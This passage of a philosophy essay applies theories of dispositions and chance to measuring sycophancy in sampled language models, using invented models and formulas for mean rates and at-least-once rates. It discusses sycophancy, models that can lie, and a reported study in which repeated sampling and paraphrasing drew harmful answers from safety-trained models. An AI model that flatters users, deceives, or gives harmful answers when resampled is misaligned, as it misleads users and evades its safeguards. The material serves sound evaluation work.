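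Most people would think a room in a house is more likely to contain a chair than a stove. If they then hear that the room has a sink, the order may reverse. On Icard's hypothesis, this could happen because more of the situations their minds generate are now kitchens. The brain would not need to store a separate number for every proposition, a supposed requirement that is one of the best-known objections to probabilities in the mind.

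Icard does not analyse propensities further. The hypothesis requires only that it makes sense to say that a roulette wheel has a 1 in 38 chance of landing on 7, so it doesn't help with circularity and isn't meant to. It identifies a person's credence with the tendency to generate samples internally, not with a single sample or anything the person says aloud. The nearest counterpart in a language model would be the token probabilities from which the program draws, although a token is a piece of an answer and not an imagined situation.

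Hofweber, Stengel-Eskin and colleagues (2024), in *Are Language Models Rational?*, define credence for language models directly. Their method is to ask the model "Is it the case that p?", where p is any proposition, add up the probabilities of all the answers that assent, and do the same for all those that dissent. The model's credence in p is then

cr(p) = assent ÷ (assent + dissent)

Suppose a model is asked whether the Great Wall is visible from the Moon, and it assents with probability 0.12, dissents with probability 0.60 and gives an evasive answer with probability 0.28. Its credence is 0.12 ÷ (0.12 + 0.60), or about 0.17. The total excludes evasive answers so that they don't make the belief look weaker than it is. Hofweber and colleagues also leave out answers such as "I am quite sure that p", because these comment on the model's confidence, and whether such comments match its credence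 should remain a separate question.

This definition depends only on token probabilities. It doesn't require sampling any assertions, and counting sampled answers would only estimate the credence. The difference matters when the temperature changes. If assent and dissent each had a single token, halving the temperature from 1 would reduce the share of assents, among answers that take a side, from about 17% to about 4%. It would be strange if changing a sampler setting made the model much more certain that the Wall is not visible. Using the probabilities at a temperature of 1 avoids this, but the formula does not specify a temperature, so the reader has to choose one.

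A number between 0 and 1 is also not enough for belief. Hofweber and colleagues argue that a belief is a state that is defective if it is false. If a model is trained only to predict text, its internal states need only help with prediction, whether or not they are true, so such a model generally has no beliefs. Further training that rewards truthful answers could make its states defective when false, and they could then be beliefs. Even so, the definition covers only revealed belief, which is belief as shown in answers to questions, and it would fail for a model that can lie.

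That limit matters for sycophancy. On one of its bad prompts, Model A might have a credence of 0.05 in the user's false statement when a tester asks neutrally, but a 0.9 chance of agreeing when the user asserts it.

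## The view that a disposition shows in a large enough proportion of cases

Someone who calls a chatbot sycophantic usually means that it agrees with a lot of false statements, and would still call it sycophantic if it contradicted one. The strict view doesn't account for "a lot", and on Mellor's version of the propensity view, Model A has no general propensity to agree. Manley and Wasserman (2008), in *On linking dispositions and conditionals*, instead include a proportion in the definition of a disposition. Roughly, a glass is fragile if enough of the possible ways of dropping it would break it.

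Vetter, in *On Linking Dispositions and Which Conditionals?*, agrees with Manley and Wasserman that a disposition shouldn't be tied to a single "would" sentence, but thinks their definition goes wrong for objects that behave by chance. This problem may be a technicality for glasses, but it affects nearly every prompt for sampled language models.

### Five problems for a single "would" sentence

Philosophers often defend the simple conditional analysis by making the stimulus more specific. "Fragile" might mean disposed to break after a fall of exactly one metre, on Earth, through air of a certain density, onto a floor of a certain hardness. Manley and Wasserman reply with the example of a sturdy concrete block with an Achilles' heel. It survives almost anything, but if it lands on one corner at just the right angle and force, a chain reaction breaks it. Vetter explains that the specific definition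 might describe exactly that fall, in which case the block would count as fragile. Choi's appeal to normal circumstances doesn't help much here, because nothing has interfered with the block and landing on that corner need not be abnormal.

There is also a reverse Achilles' heel. A delicate crystal glass might survive one particular fall and break in all the others, yet it would count as sturdy under a definition that happened to use that fall. Chatbots could have an Achilles' heel or its reverse. Suppose a chatbot contradicts every false statement except the claim that Sydney is the capital of Australia. A tester who used only that claim would conclude that the chatbot was thoroughly sycophantic.

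Keeping the stimulus broad leads to the problem that Manley and Wasserman call accidental closeness. Which situations are closest in Lewis's sense can be an accident, and so can the truth of a "would" sentence that depends on them. In an example from Vetter's work on multi-track dispositions, people take more care not to hit a vase than not to move it to a warmer room. The closest situation in which something stresses the vase may therefore be a change of temperature, which it would survive. It is then false that the vase would break under stress, partly because its owners are careful. Similarly, suppose that a company uses Model A, with greedy decoding, as a geography tutor, and that all 100 of the model's bad prompts concern users' jobs. It might be true that A would contradict a user who said something false, but only because of who its users are.

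Dispositions also come in degrees, which "would" sentences don't capture. In a 2007 paper that Friend and Kimpton-Nye quote, Manley and Wasserman point out that one glass can be more disposed to break than another although both would break if they fell. Excluding finks and masks more carefully would not reveal the difference. The standards for having a disposition also vary with context. Vetter notes that something can be fragile by the standards of aeronautics but not by those of everyday life. Likewise, a hospital might call a chatbot sycophantic for a level of agreement that a games company would ignore. Context could change the threshold on a scale of fragility or sycophancy, but a single "would" sentence supplies no scale.

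The last problem is that some dispositions have no particular stimulus. A loquacious person talks when happy or sad, in company or alone, so there is nothing to put after "if". A chatbot that compliments its users whatever they write would be similar.

### The definition

Let C be a stimulus and M a manifestation. On this view, a thing has the disposition to show M in response to C just in case it would show M in a suitable proportion of *C-cases*. A C-case is one specific way C can happen, and according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy it specifies everything causally relevant to the manifestation. If C is "a user states something false", one C-case is a particular false statement along with the rest of the context.

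Manley and Wasserman originally wrote "most" where the definition now has "a suitable proportion". "Most" is too strong for some dispositions. In an example that Vetter repeats, Fred is disposed to become violent in the evening, although he would become violent on only about one evening in three.

The concrete block would break in very few of the ways it could fall, so it isn't fragile. The crystal glass is still fragile, because its one lucky fall hardly changes the proportion. No single case is decisive, so it matters less which one is closest. One glass is more fragile than another if it would break in a larger proportion of cases, and context determines how large a proportion is enough for "fragile". For loquacity, every situation counts as a C-case.

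The definition also deals with finks and masks if the cases vary an object's surroundings. A glass in bubble wrap would still break in many of the cases in which it falls, since most of them involve no bubble wrap. Similarly, a chatbot behind a filter that blocks flattery can still be disposed to flatter.

Choi's guarantee no longer holds, because a fragile glass might fall in one of the harmless ways. But Manley and Wasserman can still explain why it is useful to know that something is fragile. People handle a fragile thing carefully because many kinds of rough treatment would break it, and they don't need to know which.

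With greedy decoding, the definition suits the invented models well. Each model gives one answer to each prompt, so A would agree in 10% of cases and B in none. The definition doesn't settle whether 10% is a suitable proportion, but it at least identifies what the disagreement is about.

### An object with a 99% chance of breaking

Suppose that an object has a 99% chance of breaking however it falls. Vetter calls this a probabilistic reverse Achilles' heel. On the standard theory, the object would break in a given case only if it breaks in *all* the closest situations in which that case occurs. In every case, it survives in some of these situations, so it is false that it would break. The proportion of cases in which it would break is therefore zero, and by Manley and Wasserman's definition the object is not fragile, although it obviously is.

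The crystal glass did not raise this problem because all the falls it would survive belonged to one case, and the other cases outnumbered it. With Vetter's object, every case includes some survivals. These have nothing in common except luck, so describing the fall in more detail would not separate them from the breakages.

Vetter doesn't have to show that real glasses are like this, because one possible counterexample is enough to refute a definition. If Hawthorne is right that quantum mechanics makes nearly all ordinary "would" sentences false, plates are still fragile. If he is wrong, there could still be an odd object with a 99% chance of breaking.

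The problem is harder to dismiss for sampled models. If each prompt is a case and the system discards no tokens before sampling, A and B both score zero for the same reason as on Choi's view, and a model that agreed 99% of the time on every prompt would too.

The score is also very sensitive to how the system decodes. When one token settles whether an answer agrees, as assumed earlier, discarding every token with a probability below 5% makes the 99% model certain to agree on every prompt. Its score rises from 0% to 100%, although only about one answer in a hundred changes.

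### Three ways to allow for chance

Manley and Wasserman had anticipated something like this. For a world with chancy laws, they suggested replacing "would" with "would probably". They also noted that a very high chance of breaking in some case ought to count for more than a moderately high one. Vetter finds two readings of "would probably" and proposes a third solution.

On one reading, an object is fragile if it has a *high chance* of breaking in many cases, and only that chance matters in each case. On the other reading, "probably" weakens the "would", so that an object is fragile if, in many cases, it breaks in *many of the closest situations* in which that case occurs. Both readings give the right answer for the 99% object, which meets the condition in every case.

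Vetter prefers to define each case so fully that no chance is left in it. Each case is a centred world, which is a complete possible world, with its whole history, together with an object and a time in that world. Since the history includes what happens after the fall, the object either breaks in a given case or it doesn't. An object is fragile if it breaks in a suitable proportion of these cases, and the 99% object breaks in nearly all of them.

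Vetter's main argument for this version is that it is simpler, because it needs only one threshold. Both readings of "would probably" need two, one for the cases and one for the chances or outcomes within a case, and there is no reason to expect context to set the two at the same level. She thinks defenders of the other versions should explain what purpose the extra structure serves, but she doesn't claim to have refuted those versions.

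She also objects that, on the high-chance reading, it doesn't matter whether the object ever breaks in any of the cases, as long as it has the right chance of breaking. This sounds like a disposition to have a high chance of breaking, whereas fragility is a disposition to break. Mellor accepted dispositions to have chances, but Manley and Wasserman were trying to define ordinary dispositions.

This complaint seems weaker than the argument from simplicity. A definition can use chances to measure how strongly a thing is disposed to break without implying that the thing is disposed to have a certain chance of breaking. Vetter's own version mentions a proportion of situations, and nobody would conclude from this that fragility is a disposition to break in a certain proportion of situations.

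One objection to Vetter's version is that complete situations are too detailed to guide behaviour, since nobody handles a vase carefully because of a sentence that describes an entire universe. She replies that if objects like her 99% example are rare, a fragile thing will usually satisfy plenty of less detailed "would" sentences too, and people can reasonably rely on those. If such objects are everywhere, then most of our beliefs about what would happen are false, and the ones about fragile things are no worse than the rest. Among sampled models, such objects are everywhere. But a chatbot user can, at least in principle, rely on the chance of the behaviour given the prompt they are about to send, which is a better guide than a "would" sentence.

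Software also provides an example of a more finely specified case. Many systems draw tokens with a pseudo-random number generator, which produces a fixed series of numbers from a starting number, the seed. Apart from variation caused by hardware, the prompt and the seed together determine the answer. Since the seed is causally relevant, Manley and Wasserman's cases should arguably include it. Their definition would then work for such a system with a plain "would". Vetter's repair is still necessary if the draw is truly random, because there is then no seed to include.

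Manley and Wasserman raised a problem with counting complete situations when they answered their critics in *Dispositions, Conditionals, and Counterexamples* (2011). Their example, as Friend and Kimpton-Nye report it, is an electron in a magnetic field that is half as likely to curve upwards as not. The proportions match the chances only if there are exactly two worlds in which it doesn't curve upwards for every one in which it does. But there aren't twice as many different futures in which it doesn't curve upwards, so some worlds would have to be exact duplicates, and on the usual view, worlds that don't differ are the same world. Manley and Wasserman therefore weight the worlds by their chances.

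A language model's possible replies also need to be weighted by their probability. In the Great Wall example, the reply could open with "No", "Well" or "Yes". If each opening counted equally, "Yes" would make up a third of the cases, even though its probability is only 9%.

### The share of prompts and the mean rate

Applied to a language model, these repairs lead to two different measures. Let w(x) be the weight of prompt x, with all the weights adding up to 1, and let t be the chance that a prompt must reach in order to count. Then

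share of prompts at level t = Σ w(x), over the prompts where p(x) ≥ t

mean rate = Σ w(x) × p(x), over all prompts

The high-chance reading gives the share of prompts. The reading that counts outcomes within each case gives, in effect, the same share, because over many runs the proportion of answers that agree will be close to p(x). A single proportion over complete situations, weighted by their chances, gives the mean rate.

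At t = 0.5, Model A's share is 10% and Model B's is 0%, although both have a mean rate of 10.8%. These shares depend heavily on the choice of t.

| Chance a prompt must reach | Model A's share | Model B's share |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 100% | 100% |
| 0.05 | 10% | 100% |
| 0.5 | 10% | 0% |
| 0.95 | 0% | 0% |

Someone worried about any appreciable risk of agreement might choose a threshold of 0.05 and find B far more sycophantic than A, while someone who wants to know in which cases a model usually agrees would choose 0.5 and reach the opposite conclusion.

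Averaging the share over all values of t from 0 to 1 gives the mean rate. A's share is 100% up to t = 0.02, then 10% up to t = 0.9, then zero, so its average is 0.02 × 1 + 0.88 × 0.1 = 0.108. B's share is 100% up to t = 0.108, then zero, so its average is also 0.108.

The mean rate therefore does not require choosing t. It also satisfies Manley and Wasserman's condition that a higher chance should count for more. If one model has a 0.51 chance of agreeing on each prompt and another has a 0.99 chance, both have a share of 100% at t = 0.5, but their mean rates are 51% and 99%.

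The mean rate is easier to estimate as well. One run of each prompt is enough for an unbiased estimate, whereas the share requires repeated runs. Suppose that a tester counts a prompt if at least half of the runs agree. Out of 1,000 prompts, the tester should expect to count about this many:

| Runs per prompt | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 108 | 108 |
| 3 | 98 | 32 |
| 5 | 99 | 11 |
| 10 | 100 | 2 |

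With one run per prompt, every prompt appears to have a chance of either 0 or 1, so the estimated share equals the mean rate. B's true share is zero, but the estimate comes close to that only with several runs per prompt.

### What the mean rate leaves out

Vetter asked what the extra structure of two thresholds was good for. One possible answer is that the share distinguishes the invented models A and B, which have the same mean rate. The variance between prompts also distinguishes them, at 0.0697 for A and zero for B, and it needs no threshold.

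These variances are easier to interpret as the chance of a repeat. Suppose that a tester picks a prompt at random, the model agrees, and the tester sends the same prompt again in a fresh conversation. The chance of agreeing both times is the average of p(x)², and dividing it by the mean rate gives the chance that the model agrees again. Since the average of a square is the square of the average plus the variance,

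chance of agreeing again = mean rate + (variance between prompts ÷ mean rate)

For A this is 0.108 + 0.0697 ÷ 0.108, or about 0.75. For B it is still 0.108.

Taking the majority of three answers would therefore reduce B's agreements from 108 per 1,000 prompts to about 32, but A's only to about 98. A company deciding how to fix either model would want to know this, and couldn't work it out from the mean rate alone.

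Vetter could reply that the complete situations still contain this information, and that anyone who wants it can group them by prompt. Two glasses can be equally fragile but have their weak points in different places. That seems right about the *strength* of a disposition. A and B may well be equally sycophantic on average, and it would be odd to insist that one number also describe the pattern. But users of A and B could still have very different experiences.

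### How large is a suitable proportion?

Vetter's second objection is to the word "suitable". She estimates that a typical fragile thing breaks in at least 70% of the cases in which it falls. Fred becomes violent on about a third of evenings. But Manley and Wasserman suspect that fragility is a disposition to break in any situation at all, since even breaking for no reason would be relevant to it. Cases in which a glass sits safely in a cupboard would then count too, and even a fragile glass might break in fewer than 1% of all cases.

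A suitable proportion can therefore be almost anything above none and below all. Vetter contrasts this with "probably". Context affects which situations are relevant to a "probably" claim and exactly where the line falls, but the word always means something like "in most of them". If "disposed" can stand for nearly any proportion, it is hard to say what the word contributes. Vetter also asks what the proportion must be suitable *for*. The obvious answer is that it must be suitable for making the right disposition claims true, but this doesn't help anyone find out which claims those are.

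The range is just as wide for chatbots. Suppose that one message in 50 contains a false statement. B agrees with 10.8% of the false statements, but that is only about 0.2% of all messages. With a threshold of 5%, B is disposed to agree with falsehoods *when users state them*, but not in conversation generally. If two models receive the same messages, counting all messages divides both rates by 50, so it doesn't change how the models compare.

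Manley and Wasserman hold that context determines how large the proportion must be, and they regard this flexibility as an advantage. Vetter's theory, on which dispositions are possibilities that come in degrees, requires only a low proportion. Vetter's *Dispositions without Conditionals* quotes Manley and Wasserman's objection to this theory, which is that in some contexts an atom is not disposed to remain stable even though it would do so in far more than a negligible proportion of the situations that the laws of nature allow.

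Words for chatbots seem to vary in the same way. Hardly anyone would call a model honest if it told the truth 30% of the time, but many people would call it sycophantic if it agreed with 30% of false statements. The wide range may therefore be a fact about disposition words, and no fault in the definition. Even so, someone has to choose the proportion, and the definition gives them little guidance. (With endlessly many possible cases, it is also unclear how to compare proportions in the first place.)

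Friend and Kimpton-Nye doubt that proportions are the right scale. If the law required every Ming vase to stay in a protective case, the vases might break less often than kitchen tumblers while being more fragile. Counting a wide enough range of cases, including some without the law, would answer that objection. Malleability is a harder problem for the view, because any pressure deforms an object at least slightly, so a proportion of cases can't capture how one metal is twice as malleable as another.

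Agreement comes in degrees too. One model might concede that the user has a point about the Great Wall, while another praises the user's insight and invents an astronaut's testimony to support it. If each agreed with the user on 10.8% of prompts, they would be equally sycophantic by a count of agreements. A tester could instead score every answer from 0 to 1 for how sycophantic it is and average the scores, but the result would not be a proportion of cases.

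## The view that a disposition is a possibility that comes in degrees

Vetter defines a disposition by its response alone. On her view, fragility is the disposition to break, and a thing has it if it *can* break easily enough. The accounts so far have mostly paired a stimulus with a response, such as striking with breaking, or a false statement with agreement. But people can tell that a vase is fragile without having any particular accident in mind.

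Vetter starts with the ordinary words for dispositions. "Soluble", "transmissible", "irascible" and "fragile" each combine a verb with an ending that means roughly "can" (the verb in "fragile" is the Latin for "break"). None of these words mentions a stimulus, and neither do their dictionary definitions. "Disposed to break if struck", by contrast, is a philosopher's phrase. Vetter searched a corpus of 425 million words of American English and found no use of "disposed to" for the lasting tendency of an inanimate object.

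A chatbot might flatter users about their poems, their business plans and their knowledge of geography. Vetter can treat all this flattery as the product of one disposition, without listing its triggers. It is less clear what makes it a single disposition. *Vetter on multi track dispositions* (2025) objects that she does not explain when two apparently unrelated dispositions are parts of the same one.

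Some dispositions seem to need a stimulus. Claustrophobia and fear of heights both show up as anxiety, but they are different dispositions. Vetter responds by including the cause in the manifestation, so that claustrophobia is the disposition to become anxious *because of* an enclosed space. Agreeing with a false statement is already a manifestation of this kind, since someone must first say something false.

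### "Breakable" and "fragile"

Steel bridges can break, but they are not fragile. Vetter thinks that "breakable" and "fragile" concern the same possibility, but that "fragile" requires more of it. One possible case of breaking is enough to make a thing breakable, so a single actual breakage shows that the thing was breakable. It doesn't show that the thing was fragile, because sturdy things sometimes break too. A fragile thing has to break in a few of the relevant cases, and in more of them than sturdy things do.

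The relevant cases keep the object's own make-up fixed and vary its surroundings as much as possible, so packing a glass in bubble wrap doesn't make it less fragile. In most of these cases even a delicate glass sits safely on a shelf, so the proportion in which it breaks can be low.

Vetter considers a simpler reading of "easily", on which a thing can easily break if it breaks in at least one situation close to some ideal of normality. She rejects this reading because it could count Manley and Wasserman's concrete block as fragile, since the one fall that breaks the block could be a perfectly normal event.

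In reply to Manley and Wasserman's objection about stable atoms, Vetter says that stability is the absence of a disposition to change. "Robust" is roughly the opposite of "fragile", so a robust thing has to survive in most cases. Honesty may likewise be largely the absence of a tendency to deceive, which would explain why a rate of 30% can be enough for sycophancy but far too low for honesty.

Vetter doesn't think counting cases is quite enough either. She imagines Ann, who gets angry whenever anyone shouts at her, even slightly, and never otherwise. Betty gets angry only sometimes when people shout at her, but also sometimes when they stare at her or politely tell her to wait. They might get angry in about the same proportion of cases, yet Vetter judges Betty more irascible, partly because her anger is harder to avoid. Models A and B are much like Ann and Betty. They have the same mean rate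 of agreement, but A's agreement is mostly confined to 100 prompts, while B could agree on any prompt.

Vetter's remedy is to count over a finite set of cases chosen to be as varied as possible. Suppose that the 1,000 prompts cover 20 subjects, and that A's bad prompts are exactly the ones about users' jobs. If a tester takes one prompt on each subject, A's average chance of agreement is (0.9 + 19 × 0.02) ÷ 20 = 0.064, while B's is still 0.108. If A's bad prompts were spread evenly over the 20 subjects, both models would again average 0.108. So whether B is more sycophantic than A depends on how much A's bad prompts have in common.

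### The shielded glass

Bird (2020), in *Possibility and the analysis of dispositions*, objects that a fragile thing may be in no danger of breaking. In his example, a wealthy collector packs a champagne glass in polystyrene and keeps it in a guarded, shock-proof vault until it melts. The glass does not break in any situation remotely close to the actual one, but it is still fragile. Likewise, a microbe in a high-security laboratory can be highly infectious although the precautions ensure that it cannot easily infect anyone.

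Bird argues that "easily" has two meanings. "The glass could easily be broken" is true of a glass on the edge of a busy table, but moving the glass away from the edge would make it false. "The glass could be broken easily" means that very little force would break it, and only a change in the glass itself would make that false. Bird thinks fragility involves the second meaning, and since force belongs to the stimulus, he concludes that an account of fragility must include a stimulus.

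In *Replies*, Vetter (2020) answers that she never measured ease by closeness to the actual situation. The polystyrene and the guards are part of the surroundings, so they vary from case to case, and the collector's glass breaks in as many cases as an unprotected one. This seems right about the vault, and it also seems to handle another of Bird's examples, a sturdy iron pot attached to a bomb that the slightest knock would set off, because few of the varied cases contain a bomb. Bird's point about force is harder to answer. Vetter can say that a glass that breaks at a touch will also break in more cases, but it seems to break in more cases because it needs so little force.

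Both of Bird's meanings of "easily" are useful for describing chatbots. A company might use a sycophantic model only to translate manuals, so that users hardly ever state anything false. The model could not easily agree with a falsehood in that job, but by Vetter's standard it would still be sycophantic, since the users are not part of the model. In Bird's preferred sense, "easily" would concern how hard a user has to push. One model might give in at the first hint of disagreement, and another only after the user has insisted for ten messages. A mean rate reflects this difference only if the prompts vary in pressure.

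### Breaking easily in at least one case

The philosopher Simona Aimar treats "easily" as part of the manifestation. Gasparri (2021) explains in *Proportional dispositional predicates* that, on her account, a thing is breakable if it breaks in at least one relevant possible situation, and fragile if it *breaks easily* in at least one. Both words then express plain possibility, so nobody has to decide how many cases are enough. Steel bridges are breakable but not fragile because they can break, but it takes a lot to break them.

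Gasparri doubts that one case is enough. "The block is not breakable, but it is possible for it to break" sounds contradictory, while "The block is not fragile, but it is possible for it to break easily" sounds fine. If "fragile" meant only that breaking easily was possible, the second sentence should sound as bad as the first.

Gasparri also describes a steel bridge in a valley with modest winds. If the winds hit it in one complicated combination of places, times and speeds, it will resonate and collapse. The engineers know that this could happen and that it is extremely unlikely. They can sensibly say that the bridge could break under little force but certainly isn't fragile. Aimar could reply that people usually ignore such remote possibilities, but these engineers have explicitly considered this one.

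Gasparri's own proposal is a hybrid, on which a fragile thing breaks easily in a large enough proportion of cases. Including "easily" in the manifestation helps when comparing how fragile things are. Suppose a Martian block and a terrestrial one are physically alike, except that the Martian block vanishes whenever an iron hammer hits it, before it can break. The terrestrial block breaks in more cases, so it would rank as more fragile if we only counted cases. But both would break under the same stresses if the Martian one didn't vanish, and a comparison of how *easily* they break can ignore the vanishing.

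A chatbot that ended the conversation whenever a user mentioned vaccines would be like the Martian block. It would agree with fewer falsehoods than an otherwise identical model, without being any less inclined to agree. *Potential problems* (Wildman 2020) raises a similar objection. In reply, Vetter suggests counting only cases that meet the preconditions for the manifestation. She adds that proportions were meant only as a formal model of degrees, and that her theory treats degrees themselves as basic.

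Suppose a model agrees "easily" on a prompt if its chance of agreeing there is at least 0.5. Model B never agrees easily, so it is not sycophantic on either Aimar's or Gasparri's account. On Aimar's account, Model A is sycophantic because of its 100 bad prompts, and one would have been enough. On Gasparri's account, A is sycophantic only if 10% of prompts is a large enough proportion. That proportion is the same number as the share of prompts at t = 0.5, and Gasparri's account brings back the two thresholds that Vetter thought unnecessary. Gasparri accepts that how context fixes the required proportion is still an open problem.

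### What a sampled model can do

Any sampled model, even one with random weights, can produce any text that fits within its length limit, unless the system cuts off unlikely tokens. If "sycophantic" worked like "breakable", every such chatbot would be sycophantic, rude and fluent in Welsh. A cut-off does make some answers impossible, but it would be strange if a small change in it gave a model thousands of new dispositions.

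"Easily" therefore has to do nearly all the work. When answers depend on a random draw, one natural measure of ease is how many attempts it takes. If each attempt is a fresh conversation, the chance of at least one agreement in n attempts at prompt x is 1 − (1 − p(x))ⁿ. Averaging this over the prompts gives

at-least-once rate = Σ w(x) × [1 − (1 − p(x))ⁿ]

With 20 attempts per prompt, A's rate is 0.1 × (1 − 0.1²⁰) + 0.9 × (1 − 0.98²⁰), or about 39.9%. B's rate is 1 − 0.892²⁰, or about 89.8%.

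| Attempts per prompt | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10.8% | 10.8% |
| 5 | 18.6% | 43.5% |
| 20 | 39.9% | 89.8% |
| 100 | 88.1% | over 99.9% |

The at-least-once rate equals the mean rate when there is only one attempt. As the number of attempts grows, the rate approaches 100% for any model whose chance of agreeing is never zero, so it again shows only that agreeing is possible. The number of attempts determines what "easily" means, and Vetter's theory doesn't specify that number.

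The models have the same mean rate, but A looks worse on the share of prompts at t = 0.5, with 10% against zero for B. After 20 attempts, B's at-least-once rate is more than twice A's. A's bad prompts nearly always produce an agreement on the first or second attempt, so further attempts on them add almost nothing, while further attempts with B produce agreements on new prompts. In general, among models with the same mean rate, the one with the same chance on every prompt has the highest at-least-once rate.

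This ordering matters for a user who keeps pressing "regenerate" until the chatbot agrees. If the user picks one of the 1,000 prompts at random and tries it 20 times, the chance of at least one agreement is about 90% with B and 40% with A. If the user instead draws a prompt at random for each of the 20 attempts, the chance is 89.8% for both models, because each attempt has an overall 0.108 chance of agreement.

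### Ten thousand answers to the same request

In *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) measured at-least-once rates for harmful answers. They used 313 harmful requests from the StrongREJECT test, such as a request for help with a deceptive email to get people's bank details. The requests didn't use jailbreaks, which are tricks for getting around a model's safety training. Five open models, all with safety training, each gave one answer to each request under greedy decoding and 10,000 answers at a temperature of 1. Another model scored each answer from 0 to 1, and the researchers counted scores of 0.75 or more as harmful.

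The table gives the percentage of requests that drew at least one harmful answer.

| Model | One greedy answer | 10,000 sampled answers |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | 16.6% | 99.5% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 1.6% | 74.0% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 1.6% | 63.9% |
| Phi-4 | 1.0% | 27.1% |
| Olmo-3-7B | 0.3% | 17.9% |

The ranking of the models also depended on the number of samples. Angell and colleagues report that Llama-3.1-8B at first gave harmful answers to fewer requests than Qwen2.5-7B, but to more after 1,000 samples per request.

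Allowing 10,000 attempts is a very generous reading of "easily". A request with a one in 10,000 chance of a harmful answer has a 63% chance of producing at least one in that many attempts. Llama-3.1-8B could therefore reach 74% while refusing most of these requests nearly every time, and it would be odd to call the model disposed to help criminals on that basis, though such rare answers may still matter to a company with millions of users. The two columns differ in decoding as well as in the number of attempts, so repetition may not explain the whole increase.

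Scoring models can also make mistakes, as Angell and colleagues acknowledge. If this one wrongly flagged one harmless answer in 10,000, a model that never gave a harmful answer would appear to give one to about 63% of requests. But the same judge flagged an answer to only 17.9% of requests for Olmo-3-7B, so it wrongly flagged at most about one in 50,000 of that model's answers. Unless Llama's refusals are much harder to score, errors are unlikely to explain most of its 74%.

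Sampling 10,000 answers to every request takes a lot of computation, so Angell and colleagues developed a more efficient way to estimate the chance of a harmful answer at a given prompt. They sample from a version of the model altered to give such answers more often, then weight each answer to correct for the change. The estimates matched those from brute-force sampling with 10 to 20 times fewer samples, but the method requires access to the model's weights. They also tried it on sycophancy and on hallucination, where a model makes up facts, using 20 leading questions for each. Sycophancy was much rarer than hallucination in both models they tested.

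The more efficient method made it practical to study rewording. Angell and colleagues had another chatbot, Grok-3, paraphrase 309 of the requests 25 times each, without trying to make them more effective. (It refused to paraphrase the other four, which concerned biosecurity.) The paraphrases often changed the chance of a harmful answer by several orders of magnitude. Llama-3.1-8B had roughly a one in eight million chance of answering harmfully on one request about spreading xenophobia. With the most harmful of the 25 paraphrases, the chance was 28%.

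That case is extreme, the worst of 25 rewordings, but it shows how misleading a single prompt can be. Ten thousand answers to the original wording would almost certainly have included no harmful ones, while a user who happened to choose the worst rewording could expect one within about four attempts. For Vetter, the user's choice of words is part of the model's surroundings, so the cases should include all 26 versions. If the other 25 had chances near zero, the average chance of a harmful answer would be about 1%.

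## Whether sampling is real chance, and whether it belongs to the weights

Most samplers contain nothing truly random, because a pseudo-random number generator computes their numbers from a seed. For the Great Wall prompt at a temperature of 1, a sampler might assign "No" the numbers from 0 to 0.665, "Well" those up to 0.910, and "Yes" the rest up to 1. If the generator produces 0.95, the answer opens with "Yes". The same seed will give the same answer as long as nothing else changes.

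An objector could conclude that the model never had a 14% chance of agreeing. On this view, whether it would agree was already determined, and the 14% only measures our ignorance of the seed. Popper thought objective probabilities were incompatible with determinism, so he would have had to accept this conclusion for a fully deterministic world. In such a world, his propensities would not apply to models A and B.

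Even if the objector is right, the weights and settings determine what proportion of the possible random numbers lead to agreement. That proportion is about 13.9% for the Great Wall prompt, and knowing the seed doesn't change it. The dispute is about whether this proportion is also a real chance of agreement.

### Chance in a deterministic machine

Schaffer (2007), in *Deterministic Chance?*, argues that in a deterministic world every chance is 0 or 1. Glynn (2010), in *Deterministic Chance*, sets out his three arguments before replying to them:

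- **Belief.** By Lewis's Principal Principle, chance should guide the beliefs of anyone without inside information. Lewis did not count facts about the past or the laws of nature as inside information. In a deterministic world these facts settle the outcome, so someone who knew them all would be certain of it.
- **Possibility.** If an event has some chance of happening, it must be able to happen given the actual past and the actual laws. In a deterministic world only one future can.
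- **Laws.** Chances must follow from the laws and the past, and Schaffer holds that deterministic laws don't produce chances between 0 and 1.

Even if nobody sees a model's seed, it is in the computer's memory before the first token is sampled, so it is part of the past. On Schaffer's reasoning, the chance of agreement is then already 0 or 1, and 14% is only a sensible degree of belief. This seems to hold even if physics is fundamentally chancy, as long as the computer runs its program reliably. If a quantum device supplied the seed, there was real chance only until the seed was in memory.

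Glynn replies that chances are relative to a level of description. Suppose two pea plants each carry one dominant and one recessive version of each of the genes for shape and colour. Mendel's laws give their offspring a 0.1875 chance of having round, green peas. If physics is deterministic, the exact arrangement of particles gives a chance of 0 or 1. Glynn accepts both as chances at different levels, and counts the particle details as inside information relative to the Mendelian chance. Likewise, the model could have a 14% chance of agreeing at the level of prompts and answers, and a chance of 0 or 1 at the level of the running program.

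The seed fits this picture less well than the particles do. Glynn's levels differ because the things at one level make up the things at the other, as particles make up a pea plant. The seed is one more number in the same program, not something the prompt is made of, and a developer can record it as easily as the temperature.

In *Emergent Chance*, List and Pivato (2015) give an account that suits samplers better. They group a system's detailed states into coarser ones and show that the coarse history can branch even when the detailed history cannot. In their example, the state is a number between 0 and 1. At each step the number doubles if it is at most a half, and otherwise becomes 2 minus its double. Starting from 1/7, it goes to 2/7, 4/7, 6/7 and back to 2/7. If we record only whether each number is low or high, we get "low, low, high, high, low". Across all possible starting points, any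 such record could continue either way, like a series of coin tosses. List and Pivato argue that each continuation can have an objective chance of one half at the coarse level. The rule is practically a pseudo-random number generator, so their argument applies quite directly to samplers.

They also say that a probability reflects only ignorance if it would become 0 or 1 for someone who knew the whole past *at the chosen level*. Suppose a gambler has thrown two dice behind a screen. You should still give a pair of ones a probability of 1/36, but the chance is now 0 or 1, because how the dice landed is a fact at the level of dice. The same is true of an answer that the program has finished but not yet displayed. An unseen seed doesn't make the chance 0 or 1, because it is not a fact at the level of prompts and answers.

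But some samplers could fail this test. List and Pivato's example has infinitely many possible starting points, while a simple generator might have only 2³¹ internal states, or about two billion. Suppose such a generator supplies one number for each of Model B's answers. Each answer carries about half a bit of information on average, so a record of about 63 answers could in principle identify the generator's state. The record would then determine the next answer, and B's 10.8% would reflect only ignorance. Better generators have far more states, and if a service picks an unrelated seed for every request, earlier answers don't reveal the state behind the next one.

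Other philosophers reject the compromise. McCoy (2019), in *No Chances in a Deterministic World*, argues that determinism and chance are incompatible. Lyon (2011), in *Deterministic probability*, holds that the probabilities in deterministic theories are something other than chances or degrees of belief.

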